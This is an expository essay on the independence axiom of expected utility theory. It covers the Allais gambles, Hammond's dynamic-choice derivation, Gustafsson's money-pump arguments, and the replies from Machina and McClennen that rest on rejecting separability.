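# Money pumps and dynamic choice arguments for the independence axiom

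## The independence axiom and four ways of choosing over time

The independence axiom is a principle of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Suppose an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets the one it picks or a third gamble, C. Under the axiom, the agent should still prefer A to B, whatever C is and however the coin is biased.

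Independence and three other axioms together yield expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Critics of the theory often target independence, because many people have preferences that violate it and those preferences do not look foolish. Defenders of the axiom have therefore looked for ways that violators harm themselves, and the most discussed of these arise in sequences of choices. The economist Peter Hammond argues that a violator goes wrong in such sequences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that a violator falls victim to a money pump, a sequence of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen answer that a violator is safe as long as its later choices take account of the risks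 it has already run or follow the plans it has already made.

### The axiom and the theorem

A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about. Let ApC be the prospect that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be gambles. The independence axiom is then the following condition:

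If the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers ApC to BpC, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The usual reason for accepting the independence axiom is that A and C never occur together. A left shoe is worth more with a right shoe, but an agent who receives A from the mixture does not also receive C, so it is hard to see how C could make A better or worse. According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), the economist Paul Samuelson came round to the axiom in 1950 after thinking at length about the words "mutually exclusive". The axiom first appeared in print that year, when Jacob Marschak and John Nash published explicit versions in the same issue of *Econometrica*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) had made expected utility respectable without stating the axiom. It mixed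 whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, which assumes that an agent may swap one lottery for an equally good one inside any mixture.

In its modern form the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has three further axioms. *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. *Transitivity*: if it finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility,

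EU(X) = Σ (probability of outcome o in X) × u(o).

The link between independence and this formula takes one line. The expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities, so

EU(ApC) − EU(BpC) = p × [EU(A) − EU(B)].

C cancels out, and multiplying by a positive p cannot change the sign. So an agent whose preferences violate independence cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, even if those preferences satisfy the other three axioms.

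### The Allais gambles

The standard reason to doubt the axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 compared people's choices in two pairs of gambles. He used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs; later authors use dollars.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

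Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they would rather have $1M for certain than take even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and a chance at $5M seems worth one more percentage point of risk. Yet within each pair, the 89% column is the same for both gambles, and without that column Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

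No utility function fits both preferences. The preference for Gamble 1 requires 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0), and the preference for Gamble 4 requires the reverse. So the familiar explanation of risk aversion, that each extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, can't explain the two preferences together. Schwarz makes this point with a similar example in *Risk*.

Whether the Allais preferences violate independence or only a stronger version of it depends on the agent's other preferences. Let A be $1M for sure, let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M, and let p be 0.11. Gambles 1 and 2 are then A and B, respectively, mixed with $1M, and Gambles 3 and 4 are A and B, respectively, mixed with nothing. Someone with the Allais preferences who prefers A to B violates independence by preferring Gamble 4, and someone who prefers B to A violates it by preferring Gamble 1. Gustafsson (2020)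 points out in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that someone who is indifferent between A and B violates only a stronger version of the axiom, on which the agent finds A at least as good as B if and only if it finds ApC at least as good as BpC.

How often people choose this way is less settled than the example's fame suggests. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 83 experiments from 30 studies and found the pattern fragile, since it is more likely to appear with high hypothetical payoffs and some designs tend to reverse it. This matters a good deal for predicting behaviour, but much less for whether a rational agent may have such preferences, because one reflective person who has them and stands by them is enough to challenge the axiom.

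### A running example

A simpler violation, adapted from *Money-Pump Arguments*, is enough for most of what follows. Let A be $1M for sure, B a 1/2 chance of $3M and otherwise nothing, and C nothing. Let p be 2/3. Then ApC is a 2/3 chance of $1M, and BpC is a 1/3 chance of $3M. The agent prefers A to B because it does not want to risk ending up with nothing. It prefers BpC to ApC because both options carry that risk and $3M is the better prize. These preferences violate even the weakest version of independence in the literature, which requires only that an agent who prefers A to B not prefer BpC to ApC.

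One might suspect that an agent like this is just muddled. It need not be, since a definite rule produces these preferences. The rule belongs to the family of rank-dependent utility theories, which Buchak traces to work by John Quiggin (1982) and others and develops further. The idea is easiest to see from a way of writing expected utility that appears in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014): start from the worst outcome, then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Rank-dependent utility replaces each of those probabilities with a weight w(p). If utility is linear in money and the outcomes run from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then

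V = x₁ + w(P(at least x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + w(P(at least xₙ)) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

With w(p) = p, the formula gives expected value. The agent here instead uses w(p) = p/(3 − 2p). Under this function, w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, but w(p) < p for every probability in between, so the agent weights an uncertain improvement over the worst case by less than its probability.

| Prospect | Chance of the prize | Weight | Value in $M |
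|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 |
| BpC | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/7 × 3 ≈ 0.429 |
| ApC | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 × 1 = 0.40 |

Mixing with C cuts both chances of winning by a third. The weight on A's prize falls from 1 to 0.4, a loss of 60%, since A gives up certainty; the weight on B's prize falls by only 43%. That difference is enough to reverse the order. The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and it never turns down a better chance of more money, so whatever trouble it gets into comes from independence alone. (It does not have the Allais preferences at Allais's stakes, where it takes Gamble 2. With a top prize of $1.5M in place of $5M, it has them.)

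Psychologists and economists call the pattern in the running example the common-ratio effect, because both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) analyzed 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect too depends on how experimenters set up the choice.

### Choosing in a tree

So far the agent has made one choice and then waited for the result. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern choices like this, where "all decisions are irrevocably made before the resolution of any uncertainty" (Machina, quoted in Etchart 2002). But real decisions often come in stages. Decision theorists draw such problems as decision trees, with squares for the points where the agent chooses (choice nodes) and circles for the points where chance determines what happens next (chance nodes). A plan specifies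 what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach.

In a small tree for the running example, an event E has probability 2/3. If E does not occur, the agent gets nothing. If E occurs, the agent chooses between A and B. Before the agent learns whether E occurs, the plan to choose A amounts to ApC and the plan to choose B amounts to BpC. The agent values these plans at 0.40 and 0.429, so it prefers the plan to choose B. Once E occurs, the agent faces A and B themselves, which it values at 1 and 0.75, so it wants A. This violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that later choices agree with the plan the agent preferred at the start. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* gives the same tree in general form and shows that any agent who prefers A to B but BpC to ApC will want to depart from its plan in this way.

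The first studies of the problem dealt with people whose tastes change. In Hammond's 1976 example, a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, would rather abstain than become an addict, and knows that anyone who starts will no longer want to stop. In the running example, the agent's tastes stay the same. It ranks A above B and BpC above ApC throughout. Only its situation changes, because it faces the risk of getting C when it makes the plan but no longer faces that risk when it acts.

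What the agent does about this depends on how it approaches a decision tree, and the literature distinguishes four ways. A *myopic* chooser treats each choice as if it were the last. A *naive* chooser surveys all the plans open to it and starts on the one that now looks best, without asking whether it will later abandon that plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), like many other works, uses the two words for one approach. But a naive chooser will accept a bad trade that makes a very good one possible, while a myopic chooser will refuse it.

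A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when choosing now. It does this by backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last choice nodes, treats the other options there as unavailable, then moves back a step and repeats. In Hammond's example, a sophisticated person foresees that they would become addicted to a drug, so they never take it. The predictions rely on separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

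A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even where they would choose otherwise without the plan. They take the drug and stop in time. McClennen named resolute choice and defended it most fully. Resolute choice requires giving up separability, because an earlier plan affects what the agent should do.

People seem to differ in which of these types they are. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione classified most of their experimental subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and rather few as naive or myopic.

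### A pump with two trades

The agent in the running example holds ApC, and a trader makes it two offers. Before anyone knows whether E will occur, the agent may pay $10,000 to swap ApC for BpC. If it makes that swap and E then occurs, it may pay another $10,000 to swap B for A. The same event E resolves both ApC and BpC, and the agent knows both offers from the start. It has three plans: keep ApC, swap once and keep BpC, or swap and then trade B for A if E occurs. B's own 1/2 chance divides the cases where E occurs into two, so there are three equally likely states.

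| Plan | E occurs, B would win | E occurs, B would lose | E does not occur | Value in $M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trade | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.400 |
| Swap to BpC, keep B | $2,990,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | 0.419 |
| Swap to BpC, then B for A | $980,000 | $980,000 | −$10,000 | 0.386 |

An agent that makes both swaps is worse off in every state than if it had never traded. It is $20,000 poorer if E occurs and $10,000 poorer if E does not. It ends up with a souring of ApC, which is the same prospect made certainly worse in a respect the agent cares about, in this case by the fees.

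A myopic chooser makes both swaps. At the first offer, it compares BpC less $10,000, worth 0.419, with ApC, worth 0.400, and pays. If E occurs, it compares A less both fees, worth 0.98, with B less one fee, worth 0.74, and pays again. The trader could have charged more, since this agent would pay up to about $28,500 for BpC and then almost $250,000 for A. An expected-utility maximiser, even a myopic one, would never make both swaps, because if it would pay to swap ApC for BpC, it prefers B to A.

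The naive chooser looks at the whole table and sees that making both swaps is the worst of the three plans, but it still ends up making both. It pays for BpC in order to carry out the plan worth 0.419, intending to keep B. When E occurs, swapping B for A looks best of the remaining plans, so it pays the second fee. A resolute chooser starts in the same way but keeps B, so it pays only one fee, for a prospect it prefers to ApC. To do this, it must turn down 0.98 in favour of 0.74 when E occurs.

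The sophisticated chooser considers the second offer first. It predicts that if it holds B and E occurs, it will pay to swap B for A. It therefore cannot count on keeping B, and accepting the first offer means ending up with the plan worth 0.386. Never trading is worth 0.400, so it refuses and keeps ApC for free. It would refuse at any fee, however small, because it foresees that it would only be paying to get ApC again. Foresight protects the agent from this trader, but not from one who offers it a way to pay up front to avoid a later choice it foresees, which is how Gustafsson's own pump works.

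## The case that rational agents must satisfy independence

### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 Hammond derived the independence axiom from three conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. The conditions apply to a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies which options are acceptable at each choice node. The norm may accept several options at a node, but it must accept at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states the conditions in roughly this form:

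- *Unrestricted domain*: the norm covers every finite decision tree.
- *Consistency*: the norm accepts the same options at a choice node whether that node belongs to a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- *Consequentialism*: if the same prospects are feasible in two trees, the norm leads to the same prospects in both.

A prospect is feasible in a tree if some plan would lead to it. Consequentialism in this sense, which differs from the ethical theory of the same name, makes the shape of the tree irrelevant. Hammond calls consistency "almost tautological", because an agent that has reached a node faces only what is left of the tree.

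To derive independence, take a tree in which chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. There are two plans, so the feasible prospects are ApC and BpC. Suppose that the agent, faced with just A and B, would choose A. By consistency, it also chooses A when it reaches that choice in the larger tree, so the larger tree gives it ApC. Now let the agent choose between ApC and BpC directly, in a tree with a single choice node. The feasible prospects are the same as before, so by consequentialism the agent must choose ApC here too. The unrestricted domain ensures that the norm covers both trees, whatever A, B and C are. If the agent would accept either of A and B, the same steps show that it must accept either of ApC and BpC. (Hammond excludes chance branches with probability zero. With them, the conditions would make the agent indifferent between all prospects.)

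The conditions also force the agent's choices to fit a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and would accept X when offered all three. Now suppose it faces the same prospects in a tree where it first either takes Y or moves on to a choice between X and Z. At the second node it would choose Z, so it never ends up with X, which violates consequentialism. A similar tree produces the same violation if the agent would accept Y or Z instead.

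The three conditions do not quite yield expected utility theory. An agent might care first about lowering its probability of death and consider its chances of winning money only to break ties. Such an agent can satisfy all three conditions, but no utility function represents its preferences. Hammond therefore adds continuity, meaning that if an option stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach positive limits, it is also acceptable at those limits. An agent that meets all four conditions must maximise expected utility.

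This argument involves no exploiter and no loss of money. In the running example, the agent gets ApC by taking A once E has occurred, but it takes BpC when it chooses between ApC and BpC directly. Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers all do this, so they violate consequentialism. Hammond points out in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that even a naive chooser satisfies consistency, which concerns what the agent does, not what it planned to do. A resolute chooser gets BpC both times, but it violates consistency because it takes B at a node where it would take A if the tree began there.

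Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the argument around regret, using an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. He could have noticed this mistake at the time, whereas someone who loses a good bet is just unlucky. Hammond calls an agent's preferences between pairs of prospects prerational if some rule for behaviour in all finite decision trees would avoid every predictably regrettable result. Preferences turn out to be prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a similar principle for events of unknown probability. Continuity remains a separate condition.

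This version applies to the preferences themselves, because it requires that a suitable rule exist but not that the agent follow it. No such rule exists for the agent in the running example. If the agent takes A after E occurs, it gets ApC from the tree as a whole when BpC was feasible. If it takes B, it passes up A, which it prefers at that node. But the objection to taking A still depends on comparing the whole tree with a direct choice between ApC and BpC, so anyone who rejects consequentialism has the same reason to reject prerationality.

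The philosopher Isaac Levi rejects that comparison. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, notes that Hammond's principle implies that an agent must choose the same way in a tree as in a one-shot choice among the tree's plans. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, denies that the two problems must have the same solution. He describes an agent whose first two options each lead to a further choice between two more. A one-shot choice among plans offers this agent four options, but at the first stage of the tree it has only two, and the rest depends on its later choices. In the running example, the agent cannot choose "B if E occurs" before E occurs. It can only intend to take B, and a sophisticated chooser knows that it would not carry out that intention. Such an agent never picks ApC over BpC, because it never has both within its power at once.

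I find no inconsistency in an agent like this, and neither need its critics.

An argument that violating independence is irrational must show that the violator actually loses something. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument and replaces it with one in which a series of bets guarantees such a loss.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

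The Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* makes sophisticated choosers lose money. Suppose the agent in the running example holds BpC. Before anyone knows whether E will occur, a trader offers to leave the agent alone for $10,000. If it pays, it keeps BpC and receives no more offers. If it refuses and E occurs, the trader will offer it A in exchange for B, at no charge. The agent knows all this from the start.

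| Plan | E occurs, B would win | E occurs, B would lose | E does not occur | Value in $M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the outset | $2,990,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | 0.419 |
| Refuse, then keep B | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 | 0.429 |
| Refuse, then swap B for A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.400 |

The sophisticated chooser considers the later offer first. If E occurs, it will prefer A to B and accept the swap. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing ApC, worth 0.400. Paying is worth 0.419, so it pays. In every state it ends up $10,000 poorer than if it had turned down both offers. It would pay any fee below about $28,600, the difference in value between BpC and ApC.

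The agent pays the trader's fee only to prevent a swap that it would be glad to make when the time comes. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers BpC to ApC has no reason to pay, since it would turn down the swap anyway.

This pump works only against sophisticated choosers. A myopic chooser won't pay for what it already has. A naive chooser refuses to pay because it intends to keep B, but it then swaps B for A if E occurs, so it ends up with ApC instead of BpC without paying a fee. A resolute chooser refuses both offers and keeps BpC. The pump with two trades works against myopic and naive choosers, so together the two pumps exploit every kind of chooser except the resolute one.

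The argument that the agent's preferences are irrational rests on six assumptions:

- Separability holds, so an earlier plan gives the agent no reason to turn down A.
- The agent uses backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some souring of X to Y. This rules out an agent that escapes by refusing to pay for anything.
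- A rational agent that knows what offers are coming does not end up with a souring of what it would have had by turning them all down.
- Rational preferences do not force an otherwise rational agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation.
- An agent with these preferences could face this decision tree.

One could object, in the spirit of Levi, that the agent never had the chance to keep BpC for free, because it could not make its later self turn down A. Gustafsson answers the same objection to a pump against cyclic preferences by saying that the payment may well be rational given the agent's preferences, but the argument is against those preferences, which are why the agent cannot count on its later self. A resolute agent with the same preferences keeps BpC without paying, so this answer depends on separability, which Gustafsson defends with a separate argument.

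The assumption about backward induction is weaker than usual. Backward induction normally requires an agent to expect that it will choose rationally even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. This is a strong requirement, because an agent that has just made one irrational choice has some reason to expect another. If refusing to pay is irrational, an agent that refused might then irrationally keep B, in which case refusing would have been a good idea.

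The pump avoids this problem because backward induction recommends paying, and paying ends the tree. Suppose, for contradiction, that refusing is not irrational. Then the agent can reach the later offer without choosing irrationally, so it would still be rational there and can trust itself to be. It would therefore swap B for A, which makes refusing equivalent to choosing ApC. But the agent prefers BpC less the fee to ApC, so refusing is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The argument never relies on what the agent would do after an irrational choice.

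### Stronger versions of independence

The pump establishes only the weakest version of independence. The expected utility theorem needs the full axiom, which an agent also violates if it prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. An agent can satisfy the weak version, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity, and still not maximise expected utility. For example, an agent might rank prospects by expected payout but be indifferent between all prospects with expected payouts below $500,000. It would prefer $1M to $600,000 but be indifferent between a 1/3 chance of $1M and a 1/3 chance of $600,000.

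*Money-Pump Arguments* extends the pump to such agents by also assuming completeness, transitivity and a principle of stochastic dominance. Under the dominance principle, an agent that prefers X to a soured version of X also prefers a gamble with X as a prize to the same gamble with the soured version in its place. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. Some souring of A, call it A⁻, is still better than B. By dominance, ApC is better than A⁻pC. Since the agent is indifferent between ApC and BpC, BpC is also better than A⁻pC, by transitivity. The agent therefore prefers A⁻ to B but BpC to A⁻pC, and the original pump works against it with A⁻ in place of A. Completeness rules out the remaining case, in which the agent neither prefers one of ApC and BpC to the other nor is indifferent between them.

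| Version | Condition | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If the agent prefers A to B, it does not prefer BpC to ApC | None |
| Independence axiom | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers ApC to BpC | Completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance |
| Biconditional | The agent finds A at least as good as B if and only if it finds ApC at least as good as BpC | The same three, and that the agent prefers every prospect to its sourings |

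The dominance principle is a special case of the independence axiom, with a souring of A in place of B, so the argument for the stronger version is slightly circular. This is little help to the best-known opponents of independence. Gustafsson observes that Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. The agent in the running example also satisfies dominance, since it always prefers a better chance of more money.

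Gustafsson offers separate money pumps for completeness and transitivity. The argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return. Like Hammond, Gustafsson has more difficulty defending continuity than independence.

### A pump against the Allais preferences

Someone with the Allais preferences may be indifferent between A and B, in which case the Independence Money Pump does not apply. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a separate pump for them, which generalises an argument Howard Raiffa made in the 1960s.

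Suppose a fair coin toss will give the agent either Gamble 2 or Gamble 3. The agent may then pay $10,000 to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. Assume its preferences are strong enough for it to make either swap. Before the toss, then, the agent can expect to pay $10,000 and end up with an even chance of Gamble 1 or Gamble 4. Apart from the payment, that gives it a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, which are the same chances it would have had without swapping.

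A trader can therefore charge the agent $5,000 before the toss to withdraw both later offers. A sophisticated chooser pays, since losing $5,000 is better than losing $10,000 with the same chances, even though it could have kept the original coin toss for free. The argument doesn't assume a preference between A and B, but it does rely on another dominance principle, which says that an agent prefers one prospect to another if each outcome of the first can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the second that is a soured version of it. Even a very risk-averse agent can accept this principle, because the soured prospect is no safer.

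### Ambiguity aversion

In the examples so far, the agent knows all the probabilities. Many people also dislike betting when the evidence leaves the probabilities unclear, which is called ambiguity aversion. This attitude conflicts with the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence for events without given probabilities. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that ambiguity aversion also exposes an agent to a money pump.

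Let H be the proposition that a coin will land heads, and U the proposition that there is extraterrestrial life. An ambiguity-averse agent may prefer a bet on H to a bet on U, and also prefer a bet against H to a bet against U, where all four bets have the same prize. No probabilities can explain both preferences, because H would have to be both more and less likely than U. Elga and Gustafsson therefore state their argument in terms of preferences alone. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and remain so as the agent learns more.

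Their main further assumption, Learning Elimination, is that once an agent has learned a proposition, its preference between two bets depends only on what those bets pay in the states consistent with that proposition. This is weaker than the sure-thing principle, which restricts the agent's preferences before it learns anything. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle are compatible with Learning Elimination.

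Now suppose the agent is going to learn whether H and U have the same truth value. If they do, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U, so the agent will be indifferent between them, and likewise between the bets against them. If they differ, a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H, and a bet against U pays the same as a bet on H. What happens then depends on how the agent would rank the two bets on the coin after learning that H and U differ:

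- If it would find the bet against H at least as good as the bet on H, it would find the bet on U at least as good as the bet on H. So it now prefers the bet on H to the bet on U, but whatever it learns, it will no longer do so.
- If it would prefer the bet on H, it would prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. So it now prefers the bet against H to the bet against U, but whatever it learns, it will no longer do so.

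Either way, the agent can foresee that its preference will disappear or reverse whatever the answer is. Suppose that preference is for the bet on H over the bet on U, and that the agent holds the bet on H, less a small fee. It may pay a second small fee to keep that bet and learn nothing more. If it refuses, it will learn whether H and U have the same truth value, and may then swap its bet for the bet on U. It would swap whatever it learned, because the fee already deducted would break any indifference. Refusing therefore amounts to choosing the bet on U, which it now likes less than the bet on H with both fees deducted. So it pays the second fee, although it could have kept its bet without paying. As in the Independence Money Pump, paying ends the tree, so the argument needs only the modest form of backward induction.

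Elga and Gustafsson also give a version for naive and myopic choosers, who trade a slightly improved bet on U for the bet on H, then trade that for an ordinary bet on U. Neither version works against someone who uses ambiguity only to break ties, because that person would not pay even a small fee to avoid it. Both versions also fail against someone who rejects Learning Elimination and lets the outcomes a bet would have had in other states affect how they rank it now. Machina defends such preferences.

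## The case that rational agents may violate independence

### Risks already run

The arguments against agents who violate independence assume that, after E occurs, the agent in the running example ignores the part of the tree it can no longer reach and applies its original preferences to A and B, as if it had never risked getting C. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that this assumption begs the question. Machina calls the assumption "consequentialism", but it is separability, which differs from the condition Hammond calls "consequentialism".

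An agent's preferences are separable across events if the value it places on a prize in one event does not depend on what it would get in others. Expected-utility maximisers have separable preferences, because expected utility is a sum with one term for each outcome. The agent in the running example does not. To show that this is a mistake, its critics put it in a decision tree and assume that it disregards C once C is out of reach. But the two sides disagree precisely about whether C may affect the ranking of A and B. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto 1990) quotes Machina's description of the assumption as "a dynamic version of the very separability" that these agents reject.

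Raiffa's example, which Lotito retells, shows where the assumption comes in. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a prize Q, and a white ball gives the agent a choice between $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M. At 8.55 the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white. At 9.00 it draws a ball, and at 9.05, if the ball is white, it chooses. Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9.05 depends on what Q was, and whether the agent would announce one choice at 8.55 and make another at 9.05.

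Someone who answers no to both questions cannot have the Allais preferences. If Q is $1M, the announcement is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and if Q is nothing, between Gambles 3 and 4. A naive chooser with the Allais preferences must answer yes to the second question. Machina's agent answers yes to the first, and so never departs from what it announced.

It does this by ranking its remaining options according to the whole prospects they complete. Let V be the agent's original valuation of prospects. Suppose chance had probability p of bringing the agent to its present node and would otherwise have given it C. The agent now ranks each continuation X by

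V(X | C, p) = V(XpC).

C is no longer possible, but the agent still takes into account the risk of C it bore earlier. Machina describes such risk as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant.

In the running example, the agent chooses between A and B after E by comparing ApC, worth 0.40, with BpC, worth 0.429. It therefore keeps B, as planned. It refuses to pay the trader who charges $10,000 to withdraw a later offer, because it knows it will turn the offer down. If E occurs, it does so and ends up with BpC for free. With the trader who offers two trades, it pays once to get BpC and then stops, so it has paid only for something it prefers.

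The agent's later preferences are as definite as its earlier ones. Since C is nothing here, the rule amounts to replacing the weight w(q) with w(2q/3)/w(2/3) once E has occurred. This raises the weight of a half-chance from 0.25 to about 0.36, so B is worth about 1.07 and A is worth 1. The agent is more willing to take a risk after it has already taken one. *Who Are I* (2021) uses Machina's label "γ-people" for agents who adjust their preferences in this way to stay consistent over time.

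The adjustment depends on what C was. If the agent would have received $1M had E not occurred, the plan to take A is worth 1 and the plan to take B is worth only 0.69, so the agent takes A after E. The agent can therefore choose differently at the same node, with the same two options, depending on what it would have received had E not occurred. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because its V(XpC) is p × EU(X) plus a constant, so Machina's rule and separability always lead to the same choice. The success of backward induction for expected-utility maximisers is therefore no reason to think that other agents should obey separability.

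Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, considers an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who treats a gamble over gambles as equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall probabilities. If this agent also obeys separability, it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. Defenders of independence conclude that a rational agent must satisfy it. But an agent that violates independence can still be dynamically consistent if it gives up separability, and the theorem does not show which of the two a rational agent should give up.

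### The mother's coin toss

Machina's best-known example is meant to show that giving up separability can be sensible. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than hand it to either of them. This violates the biconditional version of independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between the two outcomes, she should also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss between them.

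She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

If the mother obeyed separability, the son would be right and she would toss again. Whoever lost that toss could demand a third, so she would never hand over the treat. Under Machina's rule, she stops after the first toss because giving the treat to her daughter completes a procedure that gave each child a 1/2 chance. A second toss would complete one that gave her son a 3/4 chance and her daughter a 1/4 chance, which she likes less.

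The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 to argue that fairness can conflict with expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain such preferences by proposing that people value the chances themselves. If a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good, dividing the chances equally makes the situation better. They argue that people who value chances this way need not be dynamically inconsistent, and that the same attitude can explain ambiguity aversion. This attitude cannot explain the running example, where the agent values a 50% chance of $3M at only a quarter of $3M.

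The mother's case is therefore debatable support for that agent. Gul and Lantto set the case aside because it depends on fairness and an indivisible prize, which may matter little to a theory of rational choice under risk. A defender of independence could also count "gets the treat after a fair toss" and "gets the treat without a toss" as different outcomes, in which case the mother need not violate the axiom. The example shows that a sensible person may care about chances that are gone, but not that someone who cares only about money may do so.

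*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a defence that does not depend on fairness. The money-pump argument is meant to show that violators do badly by their own lights. That depends on whether they value prospects only for their possible outcomes. If an agent's attitudes to prospects are part of what it ultimately cares about, its behaviour in a tree may serve its ends even where it looks wasteful to someone who counts only the outcomes.

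### Keeping to a plan

McClennen also gives up separability, but arrives there by taking Hammond's argument apart. McClennen (1990) shows that four conditions on choice in decision trees together imply both that an agent's preferences form an ordering and that they satisfy independence. In Lotito's presentation, two of them are dynamic consistency and separability. The other two are:

- *Simple reduction*: if the agent makes only one choice, at the start, it ranks its plans by the prospects they lead to.
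- *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence*: the agent accepts the same plans whether it must carry them out step by step or can settle everything with one choice at the start.

Independence follows from applying the four conditions in turn. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. By simple reduction, it takes A when it faces just those two options. By separability, it also takes A when it reaches that choice after E. By dynamic consistency, it must plan at the start to take A. Coincidence then requires it to choose the same plan if it could commit to one at the start. That choice would be between ApC and BpC, so by simple reduction it prefers ApC to BpC.

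An agent that prefers A to B but BpC to ApC must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Which one it violates depends on how it approaches the tree:

| Chooser | Plan before E | Choice after E | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | B | A | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | A | A | Coincidence |
| Resolute | B | B | Separability |

A sophisticated chooser would pick BpC, the lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, if it were offered outright. She will not plan for it when the plan requires choosing B later, because she foresees that she would not choose B then. Levi defends this difference against Hammond, who holds that she should choose the same way in both cases. McClennen thinks the agent should instead give up separability, the requirement that she choose at each later point as she would if the decision problem began there. His reason is practical: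 she can then carry out the plan she judged best at the start.

Proponents of money-pump arguments claim that a set of preferences is irrational because an agent with them ends up worse off than it needed to be. McClennen applies the same test to the way an agent chooses. In the pump with an upfront payment, the resolute chooser has the same preferences as the sophisticated chooser but ends up $10,000 richer in every state. In the pump with two trades, the resolute chooser gets a prospect worth 0.419, while the sophisticated chooser gets one worth 0.400. If losses are evidence of irrationality, these losses count against separability at least as much as against the preferences.

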